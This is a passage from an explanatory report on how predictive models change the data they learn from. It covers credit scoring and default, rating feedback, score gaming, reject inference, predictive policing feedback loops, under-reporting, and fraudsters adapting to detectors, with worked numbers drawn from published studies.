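The company lent to 4,348 clients, and 12% of the loans went to collection, which usually meant three or more missed payments. Each extra percentage point on the monthly contract rate raised that share by an estimated 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to +1.1 percentage points. Karlan and Zinman made eight such estimates, using different measures of default. Seven were positive, but only one was even marginally significant.

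For the lender whose default rate rose from 10% to 16%, this suggests that a higher interest rate alone is an unlikely explanation. Even at the top of the range, the lender would have to add about 5.5 points to its monthly rate to cause a six-point rise in defaults. But the South African loans were mostly four-month loans, on which interest makes up a small part of each payment. Cutting the monthly rate from 11.75% to 8.25% lowers the payment on such a loan by only about 7%, if interest is due on the remaining balance. Raising the annual rate on a 30-year mortgage from 6% to 9% increases the payment by about a third, so the South African result may be a poor guide to long loans.

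The promise of cheap future credit had a clearer effect, reducing the share of loans in collection by 2.5 percentage points and default by 13% to 21% across the three measures. A score that sets the price of the next loan can therefore affect repayment of the current one. If a new model weakens the link between paying on time and getting a better rate, defaults may rise among existing borrowers even if their features and current prices stay the same.

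Offering higher interest rates seemed to attract slightly riskier borrowers, but none of these estimates was statistically significant. Every client in the trial had repaid earlier loans well, so it provides little evidence about first-time borrowers, who normally defaulted twice as often as repeat borrowers.

### Ratings that make themselves accurate

The trial held the lender's view of each client fixed while the interest rate changed. In corporate lending, the rating and the interest rate often move together, because many debt contracts raise a firm's rate when a rating agency downgrades it. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) models this loop. The rating sets the interest rate, which affects when the firm's owners choose to default, and the risk of default determines which rating is accurate.

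In this model, a high rating and a low rating can each be accurate for the same firm. Suppose an agency gives high ratings to firms with a default risk below 5%. One firm would pay 5% interest and have a 4% risk of default with a high rating, but would pay 12% interest and have a 20% risk with a low rating. Either rating would be accurate, so the agency's accuracy record could not show that the low rating had caused most of the risk.

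Now suppose a weak economy adds two points to the firm's risk at either interest rate. The firm's risk rises from 4% to 6%, which is too high for it to keep the high rating. The agency downgrades it, its interest rate rises and its risk goes up to 22%. The weak economy accounts for two points of the 18-point increase, and the feedback loop accounts for the other 16. Manso shows that in this way small shocks can cause sudden downgrades of several grades, or even immediate default.

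In one of Manso's numerical examples, the expected cost of bankruptcy was close to zero under the most lenient accurate ratings and about 10% of the firm's asset value under the harshest. These figures are calculated, not taken from lending records. Whether several ratings can be accurate also depends on how the firm's cash flow behaves. Under a simpler assumption, Manso's model has only one accurate rating.

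Some evidence comes from real firms. Manso cites a natural experiment by Kliger and Sarig (2000). In 1982 Moody's divided its rating classes more finely, splitting A into A1, A2 and A3, for example, and bond yields moved in the direction the finer ratings implied. *Feedback Effects of Rating Downgrades* estimates the losses that downgrades from investment grade to junk caused at US firms, and finds significant losses at a third of them. Because a downgrade can also reveal existing bad news, the estimate relies on a model of how share prices and ratings move.

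Agencies may also delay or avoid downgrades to prevent the feedback loop. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that agencies were slower and less likely to downgrade firms whose borrowing costs would rise as a result. The effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients, which suggests a commercial motive. Late downgrades would distort a check of the ratings' accuracy, because some firms would default while still rated too high.

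### Applicants who learn the rule

Loan apps in Kenya score people on how they use their phones, which gives borrowers a reason to use them differently. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built an app that imitated these products and recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants cash rewards instead.

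In some weeks the app paid people for a single behaviour, choosing the behaviour and the amount at random. This measured how easily people could change each behaviour. An extra US cent per text led to about 24.5 more texts a week, while an extra cent per person called during working hours led to only about 0.5 more people called.

The researchers then offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they were, for example, high-income earners. Some participants saw only the offer, and others also saw the scoring rule. The researchers tested a standard rule, fitted to ordinary phone use, and a rule that accounted for gaming.

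In the model, a person changes a behaviour by β/c, where β is the reward for each unit of the behaviour and c measures how hard it is to change. If everyone had the same c, all scores would rise by the same amount and the lender could subtract it. Scores become less accurate because c differs between people. Suppose a rule gives half a point per call, and one applicant adds 20 calls while another adds 50, so their scores rise by 10 and 25 points. Subtracting the average rise of 17.5 leaves the first score 7.5 points too low and the second 7.5 points too high. In the Kenyan data, people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times easier to game the score than people at the 10th.

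The adjusted rule gives less weight to behaviours that are easy to change. When predicting income, it cut the penalty for each outgoing text from about 0.40 cents to 0.11 cents, but hardly changed the reward for each outgoing call. The table shows the typical error in dollars, averaged over the predictions of income, intelligence and phone activity. The average weekly payout was about $3.

| Conditions | Standard rule | Rule adjusted for gaming |
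|---|---|---|
| No reward for a high score | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Reward, rule kept secret | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Reward, rule disclosed | 4.93 | 4.31 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. A later version of the study, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), reports that disclosure raised the adjusted rule's error by only 9.3%, with a standard error of 4.2 points.

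People who did not see the income rule often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction, making fewer calls and sending more texts, but these changes could have been due to chance. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) notes that most studies assume people know the rule and respond to it optimally. If applicants do not know a lender's rule, gaming may therefore be a weaker cause of drift than theory suggests, at least until the rule leaks.

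The experiment compared the app's guesses with characteristics such as the income that participants had reported at the start, and it had no repayment outcomes, so any change in phone use was almost certainly gaming. In lending, a change in features may also be a real improvement. To tell the two apart, a lender has to check whether applicants whose features improved also repaid more often.

### Lenders who stop looking beyond the score

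Loan officers can learn things that no score contains, such as whether an applicant's job is at risk or whether an appraiser has inflated the value of a house. Collecting this "soft" information takes time, and a lender that sells its loans to investors has much less reason to do it than one that keeps them, because investors can price only what they can verify.

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, looked for this effect in US subprime mortgages made between 1997 and 2006 and sold to investors as securities. Such sales grew rapidly after 2000. The borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006. Interest rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same credit score, especially at low scores, where soft information should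 be most useful.

The researchers then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict which later loans would default within two years. The model predicted too few defaults in every year from 2001 to 2006. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, and the model's average prediction was 7.8 percentage points too low. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and for loans that were large relative to the value of the house.

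Several checks support the explanation. From 2003 onwards, the errors were larger for loans with little documentation of income and assets than for fully documented ones, although the two types were common in largely the same neighbourhoods. In a control test, models fitted to earlier loans predicted defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, before sales to investors became so common, with an average error close to zero.

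Gaming is another possible explanation for the errors. Borrowers who had inflated their scores to get a mortgage should have seen those scores fall soon afterwards. Such falls were more common among borrowers with high scores, the opposite of the pattern expected if gaming explained the errors. This is only moderate evidence against gaming, because a new mortgage and its payments can also change a borrower's score.

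Whether this counts as self-caused drift depends on the comparison. A different score built from the same verifiable facts would have given lenders the same reason to neglect other information about borrowers, so r_1(old), the default rate under the old model, would have risen too. A holdout group that used an older score would then have shown no self-caused drift. If investors had not priced loans from scores and other verifiable facts, lenders would have had more reason to keep checking the other information. The drift came from the whole market's reliance on verifiable facts, and a test inside one lender cannot detect that effect.

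### How much falling house prices explain

The mortgage data also contain a large outside shock. House prices fell after 2006, and borrowers who owe more than their house is worth cannot pay off the loan by selling it. Rajan and colleagues measured the effect by adding to the default model the change in house prices in the borrower's state over the two years after the loan. No forecaster could have known this figure at the time, so the test favors house prices as an explanation for the errors. The table shows how far the predictions fell short on average, in percentage points.

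| Loans made in | Model fitted to 1997–2000 | Model refitted on all earlier years | Refitted model with house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

For 2006 loans, accounting for house prices removed 9.0 of the 15.1 points that remained after refitting, or about 60%. For 2005 loans, it removed about 40%. It made little difference for loans made between 2001 and 2004, most of which came due for this test while prices were still rising.

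The remaining error measures the lenders' behaviour only roughly, because a state average misses local falls in price, and unemployment or other outside events may account for some of the error. Dividing the error between the two causes also assumes that their effects add together. Rajan and colleagues think sales to investors and falling house prices may have made each other's effects worse. If so, the split would depend on the order of comparison, as in the earlier example of a recession and higher loan prices.

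The pandemic caused a different kind of outside shift because it changed the scores themselves, as Driscoll and colleagues' study of subprime car loans showed. A lender facing a similar shift would need to check who has entered each score band before asking whether its own prices had done harm.

### Refused applicants

Models that predict default learn only from loans that lenders made. The South African company refused half of its new applicants, and about 30% of its first-time borrowers defaulted. The default rate among all new applicants could therefore have been anywhere from 15%, if every refused applicant would have repaid, to 65%, if none would have. The width of this range, 50 percentage points, equals the refusal rate.

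Lenders call attempts to narrow this range "reject inference". One common method fits a model to approved loans, uses it to predict the outcomes of refused applicants, and then refits the model to all applicants. This adds no information. If the lender uses logistic regression and enters the predicted probabilities as outcomes, the second fit returns the same parameters as the first.

Another method gives more weight to approved applicants who resemble the refused ones. Like the weighting of patients described earlier, it works only if the records contain the information behind the decisions. This condition fails when loan officers use soft information that isn't recorded. The South African company combined a credit score with officers' judgement, and its reasons for refusal included suspected fraud and unconfirmed employment.

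Suppose 100 applicants have identical records. An officer interviews them, approves 60 with a 10% risk of default and refuses the other 40, whose risk is 40%. In the lender's data, people with these records default at a rate of 10%, and reweighting the data gives the same estimate for the refused group. If the lender later drops the interviews and approves everyone, the default rate rises to 22%, although no applicant has become riskier.

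The mortgage models' failure fits this pattern. A model fitted to loans made after careful checks learned the risk of borrowers who had passed those checks, so it predicted too few defaults when the checks became weaker. A lender that keeps its loans could make the same mistake by replacing its loan officers with a score that looks accurate.

Some lenders assume instead that refused applicants default, say, twice as often as approved ones in the same band. This may be closer to the truth, but the multiplier is a judgement that the lender cannot confirm from its own data.

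The direct solution is to lend to an exploration sample, a random share of the applicants who would normally be refused. With 400 loans and a 40% default rate, the margin of error on that rate is about 4.8 percentage points. At the South African company's median loan of about $150, those loans would put about $60,000 at risk. The sample shows how people repay at the price they were charged, so if they were charged more than other borrowers, the results may mix the effect of the price with the applicants' own risk. Some of these borrowers may also be harmed by a debt they cannot repay. A later section explains how to weight such a sample.

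Karlan and Zinman randomised prices but not approvals. Loan officers still refused 13.5% of the people who answered the letters, so even this trial has no repayment records for them.

### What a lender would have to record

The evidence on these channels differs greatly in how close it comes to ordinary lending, and each channel requires different records.

| Channel | Source of the evidence | What to record | Useful comparison |
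|---|---|---|---|
| Price raises default | Randomised trial on real loans (Karlan and Zinman) | Rate offered, rate charged, any promised future rate, and the rate the old model would have set | Borrowers with similar features and randomly different discounts |
| Rating and price reinforce each other | Theory and a numerical example (Manso); statistical estimates from real firms | Date of each rating change and of each resulting price change | Firms with and without contracts that link price to rating |
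| Applicants game the score | Randomised experiment with cash rewards, not loans (Björkegren and colleagues) | Features some months before, at and after application; what applicants knew about the rule | Repayment by people whose features changed shortly before they applied |
| Staff neglect other information | Observational data on real mortgages (Rajan and colleagues) | Checks made, officers' notes and overrides, and whether the lender sold the loan | Random groups of applications with and without the extra checks |
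| Refusals hide outcomes | Real refusal rates; the calculations above use invented risks | Every application, the reason for refusal, and who or what made the decision | Exploration sample |
| Outside events | Observational data on real mortgages and car loans | Local house prices and unemployment; borrowers' earlier scores | Loans approved and priced under rules that did not change |

For price effects, the lender also needs the log of predictions described earlier. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues calculate how much accuracy a lender loses when it replaces one model with another and predictions affect outcomes linearly. If a forecast was as accurate as possible under the old model, its mean squared error rises by α² × d² under the new one, where α is the strength of the predictions' effect on outcomes and d² is the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions.

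This increase can be very hard to see. Suppose that each extra ten points of predicted risk raise the true risk by one point (α = 0.1), and that the two models' predictions typically differ by five points. The squared error then grows by 0.000025, compared with a normal level of about 0.09 for loans with a 10% default rate. A lender that monitors only overall accuracy would probably miss this increase. Among loans for which the new model predicts five points more risk than the old one, however, the default rate rises by half a point, which a large lender could detect with a randomised comparison.

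## Feedback in predictive policing

Police records, like a lender's, have selective labels, because a crime that nobody reports is recorded only if an officer comes across it. Many police forces use software to forecast where crime will happen and send patrols to the places with the highest forecasts. The patrols find incidents there, and the software may then count these as evidence that the forecast was right.

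Police records include reported incidents, which come from residents, mostly victims and witnesses. They also include discovered incidents, which come from officers on patrol, who can only find what happens where they are.

### How an incident raises the next forecast

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the method behind PredPol, one of the largest US vendors of such software. The program divides a city into boxes 150 metres wide and estimates the rate of crime in box n at time t:

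λ_n(t) = μ_n + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

Here μ_n is the box's background rate, and the sum runs over past incidents in the box, at times t_i. Each incident immediately raises the forecast by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off. This approach comes from models of earthquakes and their aftershocks.

Suppose a box normally has 0.05 incidents a day, with θ at 0.2 and ω at 0.1 per day. One new incident raises its forecast to 0.07, and half of the increase is gone after a week. That 40% rise may be enough to put the box on the next day's patrol map. The formula doesn't account for patrols, so an incident that an officer found counts as much as one that a resident reported.

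### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested the PredPol method on drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because health surveys measure drug use independently of the police. They used a national survey and a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics to estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many recorded drug arrests as the rest of Oakland.

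The researchers then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It mostly flagged squares that the records already over-represented. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups.

Up to this point the patrols had no effect on the data. To add feedback, Lum and Isaac increased the number of observed crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols and included the extra crimes in the next day's input. The forecast for targeted squares then exceeded the forecast for the others by a growing margin.

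The Markup (2021), a news organisation, points out that no police force acted on these forecasts, and critics objected that PredPol does not predict drug crime. Lum replied to such objections in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. Lum argues that any records with uneven coverage cause the same problem, and that the feedback result holds even if the survey estimates are wrong. That is true, but the result also follows almost directly from the assumed 20% figure. An operator would have to measure how much more crime the patrols actually find.

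### Two areas with almost the same crime rate

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain why the gap keeps growing. They model the records as an urn of balls, one per recorded incident, red for area A and black for area B. Each day someone draws a ball at random, sends the only officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. The chance of finding a crime equals the area's true crime rate, and the aim is to patrol each area in proportion to its crime.

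Suppose the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, so A should get 10/21 of the patrols, or 47.6%. If the patrols start evenly split, A supplies 47.6% of the new incidents. But once the patrols follow the records, A gets 47.6% of the patrols and supplies only 45.2% of the new incidents. Its share keeps falling, and Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run every patrol goes to B.

The long-run outcome can take a very long time to appear, however. On average, the number of records from A grows as the 10/11 power of the number from B. If each area starts with 10 records, A's share of the records drops to 10% only after about 350 billion incidents. With crime rates of 10% and 30%, it takes about 300 incidents.

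When the crime rates are close, early luck matters more than this slow slide. If two areas have identical crime rates and 10 records each, A's eventual share of patrols is random, with a 95% chance of lying between about 29% and 71%. Running the system longer does not bring the share to the correct 50%.

Runaway feedback develops faster when a forecast discards old incidents, because new incidents then make up more of the record. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with two Oakland neighbourhoods, giving each recorded incident a 1% chance of being discarded every day. The busier neighbourhood should have received 56.7% of the patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share converged on 100%.

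### What residents' reports change

Residents report crimes wherever the officer happens to be, which pulls the forecast back towards the truth. Let w_r be the weight of reported incidents and w_d = 1 − w_r the weight of discovered ones. Residents report at rates r_A and r_B, and officers discover at rates d_A and d_B. Area A's share of the patrols settles at the point where new records arrive in the same proportions as the old ones:

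x* = (1 + κ)/2 − √( ((1 + κ)/2)² − λ*κ )

where λ* = r_A / (r_A + r_B) is the correct share, and

κ = w_r(r_A + r_B) / (w_d(d_B − d_A))

compares the weight of the reports with the weighted gap in discoveries. Suppose again that the true rates are 10% and 11%, and that both reports and discoveries match them. With equal weights, κ is 0.105/0.005 = 21, and x* = 11 − √(121 − 10) = 46.4%. If reported incidents have a weight of only 0.1, κ is 2.33 and x* is 37.6%. The distortion is much larger when the areas differ more:

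| Weight of reported incidents | A's share of patrols, rates of 10% and 11% | A's share of patrols, rates of 10% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct share) | 47.6% | 25.0% |
| 0.5 | 46.4% | 17.7% |
| 0.1 | 37.6% | 4.7% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

The strength of the loop therefore depends on who supplies the records. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), about 80% of crime reports come from victims or witnesses and about 6% from police on the scene. If 6% of the records came from patrols, area A would get about 47.5% of the patrols in the first example and 24% in the second, which is nearly right. Burglary is probably close to this case. Drug possession is the opposite, because there is rarely a victim to call the police.

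### Correcting the inputs

Ensign and colleagues propose filtering the incident records that go into the forecasting software, without changing the software itself. When an officer discovers an incident, the force discards the record with a probability equal to that area's share of the patrols. Suppose A gets 30% of the patrols and B gets the rest. In 100 days the officer finds on average 3.0 incidents in A and 7.7 in B. The force keeps 70% of the records from A and 30% of those from B, which leaves averages of 2.1 and 2.31. A's share of the remaining records is 47.6%, which is the correct figure, and any other split of the patrols would give the same answer.

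Weighting each discovered incident by the inverse of its area's share of patrols has the same effect without discarding data. Reported incidents need no filter, but reports from the area the officer did not visit have to count in full.

The filter was also tested on the PredPol algorithm itself, with simulated crime in the Oakland neighbourhoods. Without the filter, forecasts varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct split. Adding it made them fluctuate around the correct split, though they were still noisy.

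The correction rests on several assumptions, some of which are doubtful in practice:

- **Every area has a known chance of a patrol.** In the urn, a random draw decides where the officer goes. A force that always patrols the 20 highest-ranked boxes discovers nothing elsewhere, and no weight can make up for records that do not exist.
- **Officers find crime at the same rate everywhere.** If two areas have equal crime but officers find twice as much per visit in A, because they search more people there, the corrected forecast sends two-thirds of the patrols to A.
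- **Patrols do not change the amount of crime.** If they deter it, the filtered records describe crime under patrol, which is lower than crime without it.
- **Residents report crime at its true rate.** Ensign and colleagues call this one of their most crucial assumptions and say that without it their solutions may not work.

A newer simulation of policing in Baltimore makes similar simplifications. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened, applies one reporting rate to every neighbourhood, and leaves out the effect of patrols on crime. The study lists these among its limitations and notes that the direction of the bias could flip over longer periods.

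### The Los Angeles trials and crime

The strongest evidence against a harmful loop comes from trials that Mohler and colleagues ran on real patrols in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013. Each day, the PredPol algorithm and a human crime analyst separately chose map boxes to patrol, 20 per shift. A random draw decided which set the officers received, and the officers did not know there were two kinds of map. The trials covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Two of the researchers co-founded PredPol, and three others sat on its board of advisors.

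In one division, Southwest, the researchers could check the algorithm's boxes on days when officers patrolled the analyst's boxes instead. The algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of crimes on those days, while the analyst's boxes contained 2.1% when officers were not patrolling them. When officers did patrol the algorithm's boxes, the share of crimes inside them fell to 3.9%. Mohler and colleagues expected such a fall because patrols should prevent some of the predicted crimes, which would make the forecast self-defeating, like the readmission score that prompts a follow-up appointment. However, the algorithm's two percentages come from 46 of 986 crimes and 38 of 981, and chance alone would often produce a gap that small.

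The paper's main result is that patrols based on the algorithm cut crime by 7.4%, or 4.3 crimes a week in each division. This estimate comes from a regression of each day's crime on the minutes officers spent in the boxes. The random draw determined which map officers used but not how long they stayed in the boxes. Mohler and colleagues infer from the length of the stops that incoming calls limited officers' free time. If so, officers would have less time for the boxes on high-crime days, and the regression would show a benefit even if the patrols prevented no crime.

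Comparing days with the algorithm's maps to days with the analysts' maps avoids this problem. The Foothill division had 346 crimes on 62 algorithm days and 347 on 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes a day on algorithm days and 8.9 on analyst days. Officers patrolled on both kinds of day, so this comparison provides little evidence about whether patrols deter crime, but it gives no sign that the algorithm's maps prevented more crime than the analysts' maps.

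The trials could not measure a feedback loop either. The algorithm made each new forecast from a 365-day history that combined crimes from days when police used its maps with crimes from days when they used the analyst's. The data that the algorithm alone would have produced, D(θ), was therefore never observed separately.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) summarises two other randomised trials. One in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that crime fell. The other, in Pittsburgh, reported that serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones, with only four arrests during 20,000 patrols. A trial in Philadelphia showed how hard it is to estimate and prevent crime in small areas (Ratcliffe, 2020).

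### Arrests in the same trials

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler looked at who was arrested during the Los Angeles trials. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days (p = 0.70). Total arrests in each division stayed the same or fell slightly.

Police made about twice as many arrests inside the patrol boxes on algorithm days as on other days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to there being more crime in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per recorded crime were similar on both kinds of days in two divisions, but in Foothill they were lower on algorithm days, at 8.5% compared with 14.9% on other days.

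This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests much more unequal than the analysts' maps did. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that both could still have been unequal, and they lacked data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest. Because the algorithm used crime reports rather than arrests, the doubling of arrests inside the boxes could not directly affect the next forecast. They warn that pessimism may be warranted for a system that forecasts arrests, or crimes that police have discretion to pursue.

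The analysts are also a questionable baseline, because people can create the same loop. In a preliminary draft, *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, González, De Martini and colleagues (2025) tested 182 captains of the Colombian police. The captains saw the number of crime reports from two fictitious neighbourhoods, could see what share of crimes residents reported, and guessed which neighbourhood had more crime. For example, 120 reports at a 75% reporting rate imply 160 crimes, while 100 reports at a 50% rate imply 200, so the second neighbourhood has more crime.

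The captains were right 77% of the time when the raw counts pointed to the correct answer, and 41% of the time when they had to adjust for reporting rates. In one version, choosing a place raised the share of its crimes that became visible in the next round. When one place also started with higher reporting rates, 37% of the captains fell into a self-reinforcing pattern of over-prediction. An algorithm that made the adjustment for them didn't help on average, because the captains who ignored reporting rates also overrode its advice. So when a trial finds no difference between software and analysts, both may be producing feedback loops.

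### Victims who do not report

A forecast built only on victims' reports avoids most of the feedback from crimes that police discover themselves, but it can still be wrong. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey of about 10,000 residents, which asked whether they had been victims and had told the police. Reporting rates ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 districts. They fitted a model similar to PredPol's, once to all the simulated crimes and once to the reported ones, and each day picked the 50 one-square-kilometre cells with the highest forecasts.

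The model with complete data chose about the right number of cells in every district. The model with reported crimes chose 20% of the correct number in Usaquén, where 13% of victims reported, and 126% in Kennedy, where 28% did. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe district needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy to become a hot spot. The pattern did not follow wealth, as Usaquén is one of the city's richest districts.

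Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate mostly restored the right number of cells per district, but they were often the wrong cells, because the correction multiplies every cell in a district by the same factor while unreported crimes are spread unevenly among them.

The simulation had no patrols that could affect crime, so these errors involve no feedback and exist from the first day. They become drift only when reporting changes, which can happen for reasons unrelated to the software. Akpinar and colleagues cite research showing that residents of Milwaukee, especially in Black neighbourhoods, were much less likely to report crime after news broke of police violence against an unarmed Black man. Patrols could also reduce reporting. According to *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025), residents report more when they see the police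 as just and legitimate. If heavy patrols damage that view, reports will fall where the patrols go, and so will the forecast.

### Telling deterrence from detection

Deterrence lowers the number of crimes where patrols go, and detection raises the share of them that reach the records. Recorded totals combine the two effects with any outside change. In this invented example, an area had 100 crimes a month, residents reported 30 of them, and there were no patrols. Patrols then begin, and the recorded total rises to 36:

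| What happened | Actual crimes | Reported by residents | Found by patrols | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols only found more crime | 100 | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| Patrols prevented 20 crimes and found more of the rest | 80 | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Crime rose for outside reasons | 120 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Residents became readier to report | 100 | 36 | 0 | 36 |

A department that kept only the total could not tell which of these histories had occurred, although they call for opposite decisions about the patrols. If it records who supplied each incident, it can use residents' reports to tell the first two rows apart and to distinguish both from the last two. The outcome in Los Angeles makes sense because victims report most burglaries and car thefts, so detection by patrols could add little to the count.

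The same separation matters when measuring accuracy. Suppose 47 of 1,000 reported crimes fall inside the forecast boxes, a hit rate of 4.7%. If patrols discover 30 more incidents in those boxes, the hit rate rises to 7.5%, and the software seems to have improved. Counting only residents' reports removes this effect. Measuring the hit rate on days when nobody patrols the boxes, as in Southwest, also removes the immediate effect of deterrence.

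Emergency calls cannot distinguish between the last two rows of the table, because a rise in calls may mean more crime or more willingness to call. Comparing similar areas can help find suspicious records. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) looks for places whose reporting patterns differ from those of comparable places, but cautions that such a difference is not an estimate of missing crime.

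Victim surveys can distinguish these rows because they ask about crimes whether or not anyone reported them, but their estimates can be imprecise. If the Bogotá survey questioned about 530 people per district and 12% had been victims, each district's reporting rate is estimated from about 63 people. For a rate of 22%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so chance could explain much of the spread between 13% and 33%. The survey also recorded where victims lived, not where the crimes happened. The US survey covers about 95,000 households, but its published results cover only the nation as a whole and urban, suburban and rural areas. Victim surveys also provide little information about drug possession, which has no victim to ask.

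Surveys are therefore more useful for large areas than for 150-metre boxes. A force could assign extra patrols at random to some districts and survey residents in all of them, which would measure deterrence without relying on police records. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 12% to 10% in the share of residents who were victims of crime, it would need to survey about 3,800 people in each group, and more because people within a district tend to be similar.

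## Feedback in fraud detection

A fraud detector scores each payment or account application as it arrives, and the firm blocks those with high scores. As in lending, nobody learns how a blocked case would have turned out. Fraud detection has the added difficulty that fraudsters notice when they are blocked and try something else.

A detector can therefore lose accuracy because fraudsters adapt to it, because honest customers change their habits, or because the firm never learns the true status of the payments it blocked. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the travel site Booking.com, calls fraudsters' changes adversarial drift and genuine customers' changes natural drift. Seasons, the COVID-19 pandemic or a redesigned website can cause natural drift. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (Mao, Liu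 and colleagues, 2018) adds promotions, advertising and new products. The firm causes some of these changes, but they are still exogenous drift for the detector.

The same is true when another model in the firm changes. Tax and colleagues give the example of a shop that screens customers at login and again at payment. Updating the login model changes which fraudsters reach the payment stage, and so changes the payment model's data. The login model's release dates therefore belong on the timeline in Check 2.

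### Why adaptation can look like a crime wave

Suppose a detector blocks new customers' orders above £500, and fraudsters start placing orders of £450. If the limit had been £300, they would have placed orders below £300 instead. The detector itself caused this change, because a different detector would have led to different attacks.

The firm notices only a rise in chargebacks, the refunds that cardholders claim for payments they did not make. A crime wave that the model did not cause also raises chargebacks. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's 2018 talk about the payment company Stripe, describes how criminals steal card numbers with malware on shop terminals and sell them for $5 to $20 each. A large theft could bring more stolen cards to every merchant, whatever detector each merchant used.

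Suppose fraudsters attempt 7,500 payments a month and the detector blocks 6,000 of them, so 1,500 get through. If a theft of card numbers doubles the attempts, 3,000 get through. If the attempts stay at 7,500 but fraudsters learn to evade the detector, it might block only 4,500, and 3,000 again get through. The number of frauds blocked would distinguish the two cases, since it is 12,000 in the first and 4,500 in the second. But the firm doesn't know how many of the payments it blocked were fraudulent.

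### Evidence that fraudsters respond to a particular detector

The best evidence comes from Instagram, not from payment fraud. DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues (2018), in *Following Their Footsteps*, studied five services that people pay to make their accounts look popular. Customers hand over their passwords, and the services use the customers' accounts to follow other users and like their photos. Instagram set a daily limit based on how active ordinary accounts were and treated anything above it as abuse.

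The researchers divided accounts into ten equal groups. For six weeks in 2017, Instagram openly blocked follows above the limit in one group. In another, it let them succeed and removed them a day later. It left a control group alone. The services reacted immediately to open blocking by cutting their follows to below the limit and then probing it. They did not react to delayed removal, even though it undid as much of their work. The researchers then extended the test to 90% of accounts, using delayed removal for a week and blocking for the next. One service, Boostgram, scaled back only once the blocking began. After months of blocked likes, every service had moved its likes to other networks that the detector did not cover.

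This is strong evidence of adaptation to a particular detector, because every group faced the same outside events and only the response differed. It is weaker evidence about payment fraud, because the researchers found published software for one service that detected blocks automatically, and another attempt at a follow costs almost nothing, whereas a fraudster has to buy each stolen card. Tax and colleagues expect adversarial drift to be gradual and drift from website changes to be sudden, but the Instagram services adapted at once, so a sudden fall in accuracy doesn't rule out adaptation.

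Payment companies mostly report from experience that fraudsters adapt. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026), a paper from Amazon, states that fraudsters change their behaviour in response to the firm's past decisions. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026), a paper involving the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, states that fraudsters adapt before the outcomes needed for retraining arrive. Tax and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about how fraudsters respond and cause drift.

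Stripe retrained its fraud model a year later with the same features, method and amount of data, and the new model was much worse. It had learned from a year of data in which the old model was blocking payments. Manapat says that fraudsters do change, but that this common explanation was not the reason for such a dramatic drop.

### What blocked payments do to the records

A firm can leave blocked payments out of the training data or count them as fraud, and both choices cause problems.

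If it leaves them out, the new model learns mostly from fraud that the old one missed. In the example above, it would see 1,500 of the 7,500 frauds and none of the types that the old model always caught. In the abstract of an earlier talk with the same title, Manapat warns that such a model will be biased towards the remaining fraud.

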